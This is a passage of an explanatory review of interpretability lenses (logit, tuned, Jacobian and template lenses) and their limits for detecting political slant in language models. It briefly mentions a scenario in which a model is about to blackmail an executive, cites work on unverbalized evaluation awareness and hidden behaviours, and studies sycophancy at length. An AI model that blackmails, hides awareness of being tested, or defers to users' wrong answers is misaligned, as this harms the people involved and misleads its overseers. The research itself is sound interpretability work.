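The Jacobian lens corrects for drift without training on the model's output. It is based on how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would change the final states, at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian, describes this effect. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the intermediate state.

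The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. A direction may lead to the word *France* in one sentence only because of what else that sentence contains. Gurnee and colleagues want to know what a direction disposes the model to say in general, so they average the Jacobian over token positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \hat{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

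Here $t$ is the position of the intermediate state and $t'$ is the position of the final state it affects. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. In the swapped example, $J_\ell$ would be the swapping matrix.

Researchers fit the lens once per model, which takes one backward pass per passage for each dimension of the residual stream. After that, each reading takes a single matrix multiplication. The full 1,000 passages may not be necessary, since 10 were enough to beat the other two lenses in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

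The Jacobian lens counts later positions too, so its top token may not be a candidate for the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed *halfway*, *done* and *consciousness* while the model wrote only numbers. On the minimum-wage question, it might rank *economics* or *controversial* above both *Yes* and *No*. That would help show what the model has recognised about the question, but the score for *Yes* is not a probability for the next word. Of the three lenses, the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting Sonnet's next token in most layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength because they want to see the steps before the answer.

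The lens gives usable results only in a middle range of layers. In Sonnet 4.5 this range runs from about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth, or roughly layers 12 to 29 in a 32-layer model. The top tokens are mostly noise before this range and switch to the next word of the output after it, where all three lenses agree. Gurnee and colleagues call this range the workspace, after a theory of human consciousness, though they take no position on whether models have experiences.

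The noise in the first third could mean that the early layers contain nothing a model could put into words, or that they do contain something and the lens fails to decode it. One experiment suggests that the model itself changes at around this depth. The researchers put a blend of two country names into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and gradually varied the proportions. In early layers, the model's internal state moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The researchers also saw this in the raw activations, without the lens.

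Other papers have adopted the range for their own models. *U-Space* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens at two-thirds of the depth in every model, such as layer 40 of 60. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages over layers 24 to 58 of 63. Both fix the layers in advance. A study of political leanings should too, because with 32 layers to choose from, some layer will probably show a left tilt and another a right tilt.

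### A word in the lens and a word in use

To test the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model had to work out, and checked how high each lens ranked it. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and large for arithmetic, rhymes and prompts in several languages. The researchers still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

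The researchers also edited the models' activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed *spider* at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant* and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same swap along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often.

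These strong results don't mean that the model uses every word the lens shows. In another experiment, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for *Spanish* with the one for *French*. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model said French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. *Spanish* ranked near the top of the lens in all three tasks, but replacing it affected only the first two.

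The lens can also miss information the model is using. Sonnet can continue a text with lines of fixed width and break them at about the right column, so it must keep track of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers while Sonnet was doing this. They appeared only when the researchers asked it about the length.

The Jacobian lens could mislead about political slant in two ways. A model might represent *liberal* after reading a user's message but never use it. Or it might phrase things in a slanted way automatically, just as it continues Spanish text in Spanish, while the lens shows nothing political. Finding nothing political with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model is neutral.

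### Party names and single tokens

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token, so it can only identify concepts that have a one-token name. Anthropic's researchers applied it to a scenario in which a model is about to blackmail an executive. *Blackmail* takes more than one token in the model's vocabulary, and the top entries included *black* and *ext*. The researchers recognised *black* as the start of *blackmail* because they knew the scenario. Someone counting mentions of race could easily have counted it as one.

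Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help, so Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally complete, ran the model on them, and averaged its states just before the word. They adjusted this average for what all the words have in common and used the result as the word's direction. The template lens found concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, whereas the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer ones. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead, as the tuned lens does. A few words also turned up on many unrelated texts, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary.

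An easier option is to score sets of words together. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* adds up the probabilities of words that suggest a test and, separately, of words that suggest real use. A political version might compare *Republican*, *GOP* and *conservative* with *Democrat*, *liberal* and *progressive*. The choice of words would matter a good deal, since a set with one very common word would start with a higher total. The baseline on unrelated text is as necessary here as with single names.

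The newer lenses need it too. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for hidden behaviours in altered versions of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, and found that the lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. They got better results with a refinement called the J++-lens, which sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately in each, and gives noisy clusters less weight. It sets those weights using questions with known intermediate steps, so it needs labelled examples, unlike the original. *U-Space* describes another variant, the R-Lens, which limits the build-up of errors in the backward pass and gives cleaner results in earlier layers.

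A party name in the prompt also makes the lens harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens often showed a fruit. But mentioning the concept in the prompt put it in the lens almost as often. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, while calling it irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often. A question such as "Do you agree with the Republicans on tax?" will therefore probably put *Republican* in the lens regardless of the model's leaning on tax policy.

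Finally, the lens gives a list of words without the relations between them. If it shows *immigration*, *bad* and *conservative*, the model may be representing a negative view of immigration, the user's politics, a view it is about to describe, or a low opinion of conservatives. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit in general terms. It is probably the most damaging limit for political research, because researchers usually need to know whose opinion the words represent.

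### Which directions the Jacobian lens favours

Two later papers ask what the averaged Jacobian captures mathematically. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret it as a forecast. Let $h$ be the state at some layer and $y$ the average of the final states from that position onwards. The best prediction of $y$ from $h$ by an affine map, in the sense of the smallest squared error, uses the matrix

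$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If $h$ follows a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions), Stein's lemma implies that $W^*$ equals the average Jacobian. Under that assumption, the lens gives the best linear prediction of what the model will output from this point on.

The guess has errors because the relation between early and final states is nonlinear and because the states don't exactly follow a normal distribution. Yan and colleagues found that both errors were large in the early layers of Qwen3-8B and shrank towards the output. This suggests that at least some of the noise in the first third of a model comes from the lens.

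They also found that most of the effect comes from a small share of position pairs. Some pairs link a position to its own output or to the tokens right after it. Others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or collect influence from many earlier positions. When the researchers built the lens from only the strongest 10 to 20 per cent of positions, it detected known intermediate concepts significantly better.

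Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the states of language models are notoriously far from normal, with a few numbers that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They add that an average of many Jacobians may not resemble any one of them, and demonstrate this in four open models. Their own account asks how strongly the average Jacobian responds to a change in a given direction $v$, and splits the response into three factors:

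$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final states. The other two range from 0 to 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, as it might for the topic of a document, and low if it keeps changing, as for parts of speech. $\rho_c$ is high if the effect is the same in different contexts. If two directions both have $a = 4$ and $\rho_\tau = 0.9$, but $\rho_c$ is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, the lens responds with a strength of 3.24 to the first and 0.36 to the second, although changes along both affect the output equally on average.

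This formula follows from the definitions of the three factors, so it holds for any distribution of states and is a safer basis than the normal approximation. But it describes only the matrix. Experiments are still needed to test whether the top tokens for a particular activation match what the model represents there.

The formula suggests that the Jacobian lens may be better at showing what a question is about than which side the model favours. A direction that makes a model favour the left-wing answer would make *Yes* more likely on a question about raising the minimum wage and *No* more likely on one about cutting taxes for high earners. These effects largely cancel when averaged over contexts, so $\rho_c$ is low and the Jacobian lens underrates the direction. A direction for the topic of taxation has a steadier effect and should show up more easily. This is an inference from the theory,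 which Ostrow and colleagues checked with a small transformer on an artificial task.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Like the logit lens, the corrected lenses need activations, and fitting the Jacobian lens also requires backward passes through the model's layers. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet normally provide neither. At most, a customer gets the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, which are enough to calculate the final logit difference between *Yes* and *No*, but not the difference at earlier layers.

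In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far findings about an open model apply to a closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded the logit difference between the two answers. To measure how much a model relies on each sentence in the prompt, they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the difference changed.

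They measured agreement between two models by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's scores explains. The median $r^2$ between open and closed models was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of deleting sentences. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the prompt.

Even the agreement on answers is partly due to the questions having correct answers. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ was 0.66 over all the questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when the researchers looked separately at questions with the same correct answer. Contested political questions have no correct answer for two models to agree on, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. However, the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons also narrowed in these separate comparisons, and it reversed where both models were right.

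The internal measurements are more discouraging. Among the open models, attention patterns were very similar (median $r^2$ of 0.90), but one model's attention barely predicted which sentences mattered to another (0.005). The models agreed closely on how far deleting a sentence moved the final state (0.84), but much less on whether it moved the state towards one answer or the other (0.20). The logit lens depends on the latter, the position of a state relative to the answer tokens. The study measured these shifts in the final state. Middle layers could behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect closer agreement there.

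If a lens shows a tilt to the left in Llama's middle layers, that is evidence about Llama. It is a reason to look for the same tilt in GPT-4o, but only a weak reason to believe it is there. For some closed models, outsiders cannot check how well an open model matches the closed model's answers. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because neither provides log-probabilities.

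## Layer-by-layer readings of questions with known answers

Anyone can look up the answer to a question about chemistry or capital cities, but there is no such check when the lens shows *Yes* at layer 20 for a question about immigration. Applying the lens to the factual questions shows at which layers the correct answer appears, and what it can mean when an answer ranks first in the middle layers but not at the end.

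### Where the answer settles

*The Hard Decision Layer* gave four small chat models 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. The options were labelled A to D, and the prompt ended with "The correct option is: (", so the next token should be a letter. At each layer, the study recorded where the model ranked the letter it finally chose. Averaged over many questions, this rank is about 2.5 when the final answer has no lead over the other letters, and 1 when it always comes first. The study defines the hard decision layer as the one where this average improves most.

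In Qwen3-4B this is layer 25 of 36, and the change is abrupt. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the eventual answer had an average rank of 2.42 one layer earlier and 1.01 at layer 25. The lens's top letter went from being right 26 per cent of the time, about as often as a guess, to 87 per cent. The final output scored 86. In the other models the answer emerged more gradually:

| Model (CommonsenseQA) | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
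|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The term "hard decision" fits Qwen well, but it fits Llama, Mistral and Granite less well. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions, Llama's eventual answer still had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18, so later layers often changed the order. The definition would also identify a decision layer in a model whose answer emerged gradually, because some layer always has the steepest improvement. For those three models, it is safer to say that the answer begins to show at this layer.

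The position was fairly stable. It was the same on all four tests for Qwen and Mistral, but on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Granite's moved by one layer and Llama's moved from layer 18 to 23. Llama's accuracy on SuperGPQA was 41 per cent after layer 23 and 32 per cent in the final output. The later layers may have made its answers worse, but with 100 questions the drop could easily be noise. In Qwen and Llama, offering three or five options did not change the position, and further training on thousands of similar questions changed it only for Llama on SuperGPQA.

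The answer labels mattered more. On QASC, a science test, Qwen's accuracy with letters was 70 per cent after layer 25 and 72 per cent at the end. When the study replaced the letters with Roman numerals, accuracy was 57 per cent after layer 25 and 77 per cent at the end. Qwen evidently needed more layers to turn its choice into a Roman numeral.

This suggests that Llama may well have information about the right option before layer 18, where accuracy is still at guessing level, but in a form that the lens can't decode as a letter. To answer "D", a model has to work out which option is right and also find that option's letter. A lens that tracks only letters will show nothing until the model has done both. The study acknowledges that it may miss other forms of an answer, such as "b" or "second".

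Suppose a researcher asks Llama political questions, labels the answers A for *agree* and B for *disagree*, and finds a tilt towards A at layer 10. At that layer, the lens does no better than guessing on questions about everyday facts, so the tilt more likely reflects a preference for the letter A than agreement with the policies. Running factual questions in the same format first would show which layers are worth examining. Swapping the labels on half of the political questions would cancel out the effect of any general preference for A.

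### Answers that lose their lead

The idea that a model can have the right answer in its middle layers and lose it later goes back at least to Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models prompts with several worked examples, some with wrong labels, and applied the logit lens to the next item. Up to a certain layer, the models did about equally well with right and wrong examples. After that layer, the wrong examples lowered their accuracy, so stopping early gave better answers than running the whole model. The researchers traced part of the drop to attention heads in late layers that copy the wrong labels, and removing those heads made the drop smaller.

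*Semantic Gravity Wells* contains a clear case of late suppression in a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study used 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is", and ran each with and without an instruction not to use that word. The instruction often failed, especially when the word was likely without it. The model still gave the forbidden word in 5 per cent of samples where the word was already unlikely, and in 44 per cent where its probability without the instruction was at least 80 per cent.

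The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and up to layer 21 the lens gives the forbidden word a probability near zero in every condition. The difference between obeying and failing appears in layers 22 to 27. For prompts with a very likely answer, the word's last-layer probability without the ban was 0.93 in cases where the model obeyed once the ban was added and 0.94 in cases where it failed. With the ban, the probabilities were 0.22 and 0.86. Within the run that includes the ban, late suppression is visible when the model obeys, because the word's probability peaks at around layer 25 and then falls. When the model fails, the probability keeps rising.

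Part of the contrast follows from the definitions, since a failure is a case where the banned word ends up as the top prediction. But the two groups were almost identical without the ban, so the gap does reflect the ban's effect. In the successes, the word is a strong candidate at layer 25 but has mostly disappeared by the final layer. The model produced this pattern while following an instruction, though it is also the pattern that someone looking for hidden opinions would hope to find.

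"Suppression" may also suggest the wrong mechanism. At layer 27, when the model obeyed, attention subtracted 1.2 from the forbidden word's logit, but the multilayer perceptron added 9.7, so the layer's direct contribution was positive. The word probably became less likely because other words' logits rose even more, as happened with the token *it* in the three-token example.

The numbers in the study's first version were wrong, partly because its code applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer and left out the chat template. The author reran everything for the new version, which also compares the lens at the last layer with the model's real output for every prompt. That check would have exposed the double normalisation.

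Claims of late suppression are harder to support when the model gets the answer wrong. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Yet linear probes recovered the count from activations at the end of the word with more than 80 per cent accuracy at most layers. The researchers conclude that the models compute the right count and that a few components in the last layers suppress it.

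The evidence from the logit lens is the gap between the probability of the model's wrong answer and that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads of the final layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its multilayer perceptron by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last perceptron widened it by about 7.5 points, and the other late components had little effect on it.

But the gap between the wrong and right answers can widen even while the right answer becomes more probable. Suppose the lens gives "1" and "2" a probability of 10 per cent each at one layer, and the final output gives "1" 50 per cent and "2" 30 per cent. If the right answer is "2", the gap has grown from 0 to 20 points even though the probability of "2" has tripled. Some growth is also inevitable because Datta and colleagues calculated the gap only for questions that the model got wrong. The gap therefore had to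 be positive at the end, and it has to be close to zero at any layer where the lens gives neither digit much probability. The measurement shows where the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one, but not that anything lowered the right answer's probability.

A more mundane explanation is that some of the information seems to get lost before the model answers. The probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the end of the word. Qwen and Gemma also answered "1" to almost everything, and a model that can't use the count may just fall back on a default. The researchers also copied activations between prompts with different counts, and found one head in Qwen's last layer that consistently made the right answer less likely. They describe this as traces of suppression, which seems about right.

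### When the user suggests a wrong answer

A model's answer can also change to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence naming a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and the highest rate for any one model was 95.1 per cent. Three of the seven, OPT, Falcon and Pythia, are base models, so training as an assistant can't be the only cause of sycophancy.

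Claims of expertise changed how often models agreed with a stated belief by at most 4.4 per cent, whether the user posed as a novice or a professor. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with models agreeing 13.6 per cent more often on average when the statement began with "I believe" rather than "they believe".

To follow the change through the layers, Wang and colleagues rescaled the lens's logits for the four options so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in layers 1 to 10. The runs with and without a user's opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer dominated in the runs with an opinion.

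In the runs with an opinion, the right answer never built up a strong lead. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's title and its claim that user opinions override what the model has learned. If the model had first settled on the right answer and then switched to the user's, the lens should have shown the right answer ahead at some layer. Instead, the opinion seems to have kept the right answer from getting ahead. The rescaling also hides the size of any lead, because the top option scores 1 whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

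In the same study, the researchers copied Llama's state at layer 32 from a run without the opinion into a run with it, which reduced agreement by 36 per cent. The reverse swap raised agreement to 47 per cent. But layer 32 is Llama's last, so changing the state there comes close to changing the finished answer, and the swaps provide little evidence of how the opinion took effect.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, intervened at every layer instead. They used science questions that a model answered correctly when asked alone but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. Their logit lens results were similar to the earlier study's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of each of the four answer letters stayed near 25 per cent until layer 16 (counting from 0), and then the probability of either the right answer or the user's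 answer rose sharply.

They then ran each question with the opinion and, at one layer at a time, replaced the state at the answer position with the state from the run without it. To measure the effect, they took $\Delta$, the logit of the right answer minus that of the user's answer, and calculated how much of the original difference came back:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

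If $\Delta$ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the replacement, then $\bar{\Delta}$ is 3/6, so the replacement has undone half of the opinion's effect.

As a control, Chen and colleagues changed the correct letter without introducing an opinion. They swapped the labels of two options, for instance moving helium from D to B, and the model correctly answered B. When they copied states from the original run into this one, the original answer didn't begin to return until layer 17, compared with around layer 12 when an opinion had changed the answer.

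So for about five layers, information about the user's opinion was already at the answer position and affecting the outcome, while the lens showed the four letters as equally likely. Chen and colleagues call this stage opinion registration and distinguish it from answer retrieval, when the lens can decode the answer. They count layers from 0, so their layer 17 is the eighteenth. *The Hard Decision Layer* finds the jump at the same layer in the same model, if its layer numbers start from 1 as they do in its formulas.

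A few attention heads produce most of the early effect in Llama, though the effect is spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma. Probes on the Llama heads recovered the user's answer better than the right one. Removing these heads eliminated most of the agreement with the user and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary questions. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters, and when the user described the answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. The heads therefore seem to represent what the user thinks rather than copy a letter.

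When the user only asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, a largely different set of heads mattered. Several of them strongly encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. This comes closer to overriding a settled answer, since the model had already given it.

A user's politics could have the same effect. Someone who writes "As a conservative, I think taxes are too high" may influence the answer well before the lens shows either *Yes* or *No*. A high score for either word at layer 20 would then reflect the user's politics more than the model's. One precaution is to ask the question without stating an opinion, then ask it again with opinions from both sides.

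### Falsehoods inside the question

A user can also mention a falsehood in passing. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested this with Italian prompts on Minerva-7B, a chat model trained from scratch mainly on Italian and English text. They made up a matching falsehood for each of 25 facts and worded each falsehood in five ways, which gave 125 prompts. One wording presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four stated it openly, for example by citing a made-up source or saying that everyone agrees on it, and then asked for the truth.

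Minerva accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the question presupposed them, but only one to four with each of the other wordings. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because the facts were the same and the model could usually give the right answer when asked for it.

For all 29 errors, Davide and Collovà checked whether the true word, such as *Paris*, was among the lens's top ten tokens at any layer between 61 and 94 per cent of the depth. It was in 25 cases with the Jacobian lens, which corrects for how later layers transform a state, and in 21 of those same 25 with the logit lens. If both lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same lens one time in eight ($p = 0.125$), so the comparison doesn't establish that the Jacobian lens is better. The result also depends on the cut-off, because in those four cases the true word ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens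 and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens.

The top-ten cut-off also matters for the researchers' larger claim that the 25 cases show suppressed knowledge. A place in the top ten shows that a word is somehow relevant, but not that the model has identified it as the answer. The true word came first in only five of the 25 cases, even with the Jacobian lens and the best of eleven layers. A prompt that contains "capital of France" would probably bring up *Paris* in any model trained on text about France, and for a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens listed several different painters at an early layer.

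### From first place to belief

Suppose *Yes* ranks first at layer 20 of 32 and the reply begins with *There*. The model may have believed *Yes* and withheld it, or the lens might be biased towards *Yes* at that layer. *Yes* could also be the answer to a question the model has only partly processed, a word associated with the prompt, or the model's estimate of the user's opinion. All of these explanations predict the same ranking, so more lens results of the same kind won't distinguish between them, but interventions can rule some of them out.

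Banned words can be used to test whether the answer is still unfinished at intermediate layers. In 250 of its prompts, *Semantic Gravity Wells* replaced the state at the answer position with the state from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. When the model had obeyed the ban, the replacement after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. This increase follows by construction, because the model decodes its answer from exactly that state. The results from earlier layers are more informative. The replacement raised the probability by at most 0.07 after layer 25 and by 0.24 after layer 26.

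So the last two layers applied most of the ban even when the state after layer 25 came from a run without it. They must have got the instruction from earlier positions in the prompt. This fits the lens's peak at layer 25 and suggests that the peak shows an answer before the model has fully applied the instruction. Calling *Paris* the model's belief is harmless here, because the model also answers *Paris* without the ban. With a political question, an early *Yes* could also appear before a neutrality instruction in the system message takes effect. The simplest check is to remove the message and see whether the model then answers *Yes*.

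When the model had failed to obey the ban, the same replacement lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15. In these prompts, the ban had, on balance, made the word more likely. Across the full set, the ban had this effect in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes.

The rival explanation for the Italian falsehoods is association. Davide and Collovà removed the direction of the false word, such as *London*, from Minerva's states in all eleven layers while it wrote its reply. Two human annotators, who did not know which treatment they were judging, rated 11 of the 25 answers as corrected. Three answers got worse. Removing a random direction or the direction of the true word corrected none. Removing the true word's direction did change 12 replies, so general disruption can't explain the corrections. Logit-lens directions worked about as well as Jacobian ones.

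This is good evidence that the false word was sustaining the error and that Minerva could still reach the correct answer without it. The result doesn't establish whether Minerva had reached that answer before the intervention, because the model may have worked out the capital of France only after *London* was removed. The same researchers trained a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77 per cent accuracy. Removing the direction the probe found did not correct Minerva's errors, so they did not seem to depend on it.

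The experiments on sycophancy come closest to separating the user's view from the model's. Chen and colleagues removed the attention heads that carry the user's opinion and got the right answer back, which gives them grounds for saying that the wrong letter came from the user. Their label swap also rules out the possibility that these heads merely produce answer letters. Neither step used the logit lens, which would have placed the start of the process about five layers too late.

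These interventions have to be adapted before they can be used to study opinions. In a factual experiment, an intervention succeeds if it restores the right answer. Opinion questions have no answer key, so if a researcher removes a direction from a chat model and the first word of its reply on the minimum wage switches from *There* to *Yes*, the researcher can't tell whether the change uncovered a preference or created one. The researcher would have to repeat the intervention on many questions, including ones where *No* is the left-wing answer, and compare the results with those from removing random directions. If the replies moved consistently to one political side, and removing random directions didn't have this effect, a latent leaning would be a reasonable explanation.

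## Comparing the first answer token with the full answer

Even a perfect logit lens at the answer position would show only how the reply begins. At the last layer, the lens reproduces the model's actual output probabilities, so studies of the final output can show how well the first token represents the whole reply. If a high final score for *Yes* does not reliably predict the paragraph that follows, a high score at layer 20 is unlikely to predict it better.

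### One preference, many openings

A chat model that favours a higher minimum wage might start its reply with *Yes*, but it might also start with *I*, *As*, *Raising* or the asterisks of a bold heading. To get the probability that the reply supports the increase, a researcher has to add up all the possible openings $o$:

$$P(\text{support}) = \sum_o P(o)\,P(\text{support}\mid o)$$

The first token's probability gives only $P(o)$. Suppose the model begins with *I* 96 per cent of the time, with *Yes* 3 per cent and with *No* 1 per cent. Comparing only *Yes* and *No* gives *Yes* 75 per cent. But if a quarter of the replies that begin with *I* go on to support the increase and half oppose it, then 27 per cent of all replies support it and 49 per cent oppose it. The comparison wrongly suggests that support is more common than opposition because it covers only 4 per cent of replies.

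### How often the two disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch on 414 multiple-choice questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written answer. The two differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for Llama2-7b, a small chat model from 2023, and in 13.3 per cent for the 70b version.

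Refusals explain much of this mismatch, since Llama2-7b refused up to 51.4 per cent of the questions. But many mismatches were unrelated to refusals. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same model's first token and written answer differed about half the time. It scored 41.0 per cent when the researchers graded the text and 34.9 per cent when they graded the first token.

Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but did not eliminate it. Showing them a sample answer often made it worse. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85 per cent of the time for Llama2-70b, mostly because the first token followed the sample's format. The written answers were spread more evenly.

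Wang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options, and the written answers were more consistent than the first tokens in five of the six models. Some of that consistency may come from models refusing the same questions every time. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the same advantage for written answers in further tests. The two methods were about equally robust only for Mistral, the one model where they gave matching answers.

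A newer check found much closer agreement between token probabilities and the model's choices. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) studied how well models answer surveys in the role of, say, a Hispanic woman. To test their use of token probabilities, they asked OLMo-2-7B, an open chat model, each survey question 100 times and recorded which option it chose. They compared these choices with the token probabilities using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The average distance was 0.034, while random answers were 0.25 away from those of real respondents.

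This is about as close a match as could be expected from 100 samples. If four options are equally likely and evenly spaced between 0 and 1, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.036.

The two results are compatible. When a model opens its reply with an option label, sampling replies amounts to drawing from the first-token probabilities, so the two measures have to agree. They diverge when the model opens with something else, as Llama 2 often did. A model that answers in an assigned role is also presumably less likely to begin by explaining that it has no opinions. But Lutz and colleagues checked only one model, with fixed options, so their result doesn't carry over to a chat model that answers an open question about immigration. Anyone who uses a lens can run the same check on their own model and prompts before looking at intermediate layers.

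### Forced choices and neutral answers

Many political tests avoid the problem of varied openings by making the model choose from fixed answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how forcing a choice affects the answers. The Political Compass has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of them neutral. The researchers first gave it to ten chat models without telling them to pick an option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked one. An early version of Mistral 7B picked one most often, but still didn't for about a quarter of the propositions.

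The researchers read 100 of the replies that contained no valid choice. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, typically with a phrase like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But 22 of the 100 argued for only one side, so at least 17 replies did both. A reply that opens with *As* can therefore still be slanted, and the score for *Yes* at the answer position may not show it.

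Röttger and colleagues then added pressure to the prompt, up to "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying once the prompt threatened bad consequences. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers contradicted each other in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions. The answers changed again when the models could respond freely, without options.

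Röttger and colleagues conclude that a side a model picks only under pressure is weak evidence of its values. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced format as a consistent way to compare many models, but concedes that it misses what they would say in open-ended answers. It also cites evidence that the direction of a model's bias is similar across questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own results partly support this defence. Both models they tested with reworded prompts stayed in the libertarian left quadrant, although rewording moved each of them further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. A forced test may therefore be good enough to identify the direction of a model's leaning, but it is a poor measure of its strength.

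Lens studies often force a choice too, though less visibly. They can do this openly by prefilling "My answer is", or afterward by comparing only the logits of *Yes* and *No*.

A more recent experiment shows how much this can hide. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values they prioritised, such as truthfulness or privacy. (Their paper is also called *Mind the Gap* but is unrelated to the one on answer tokens.) The models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they chose one of these neutral answers in 48.2 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

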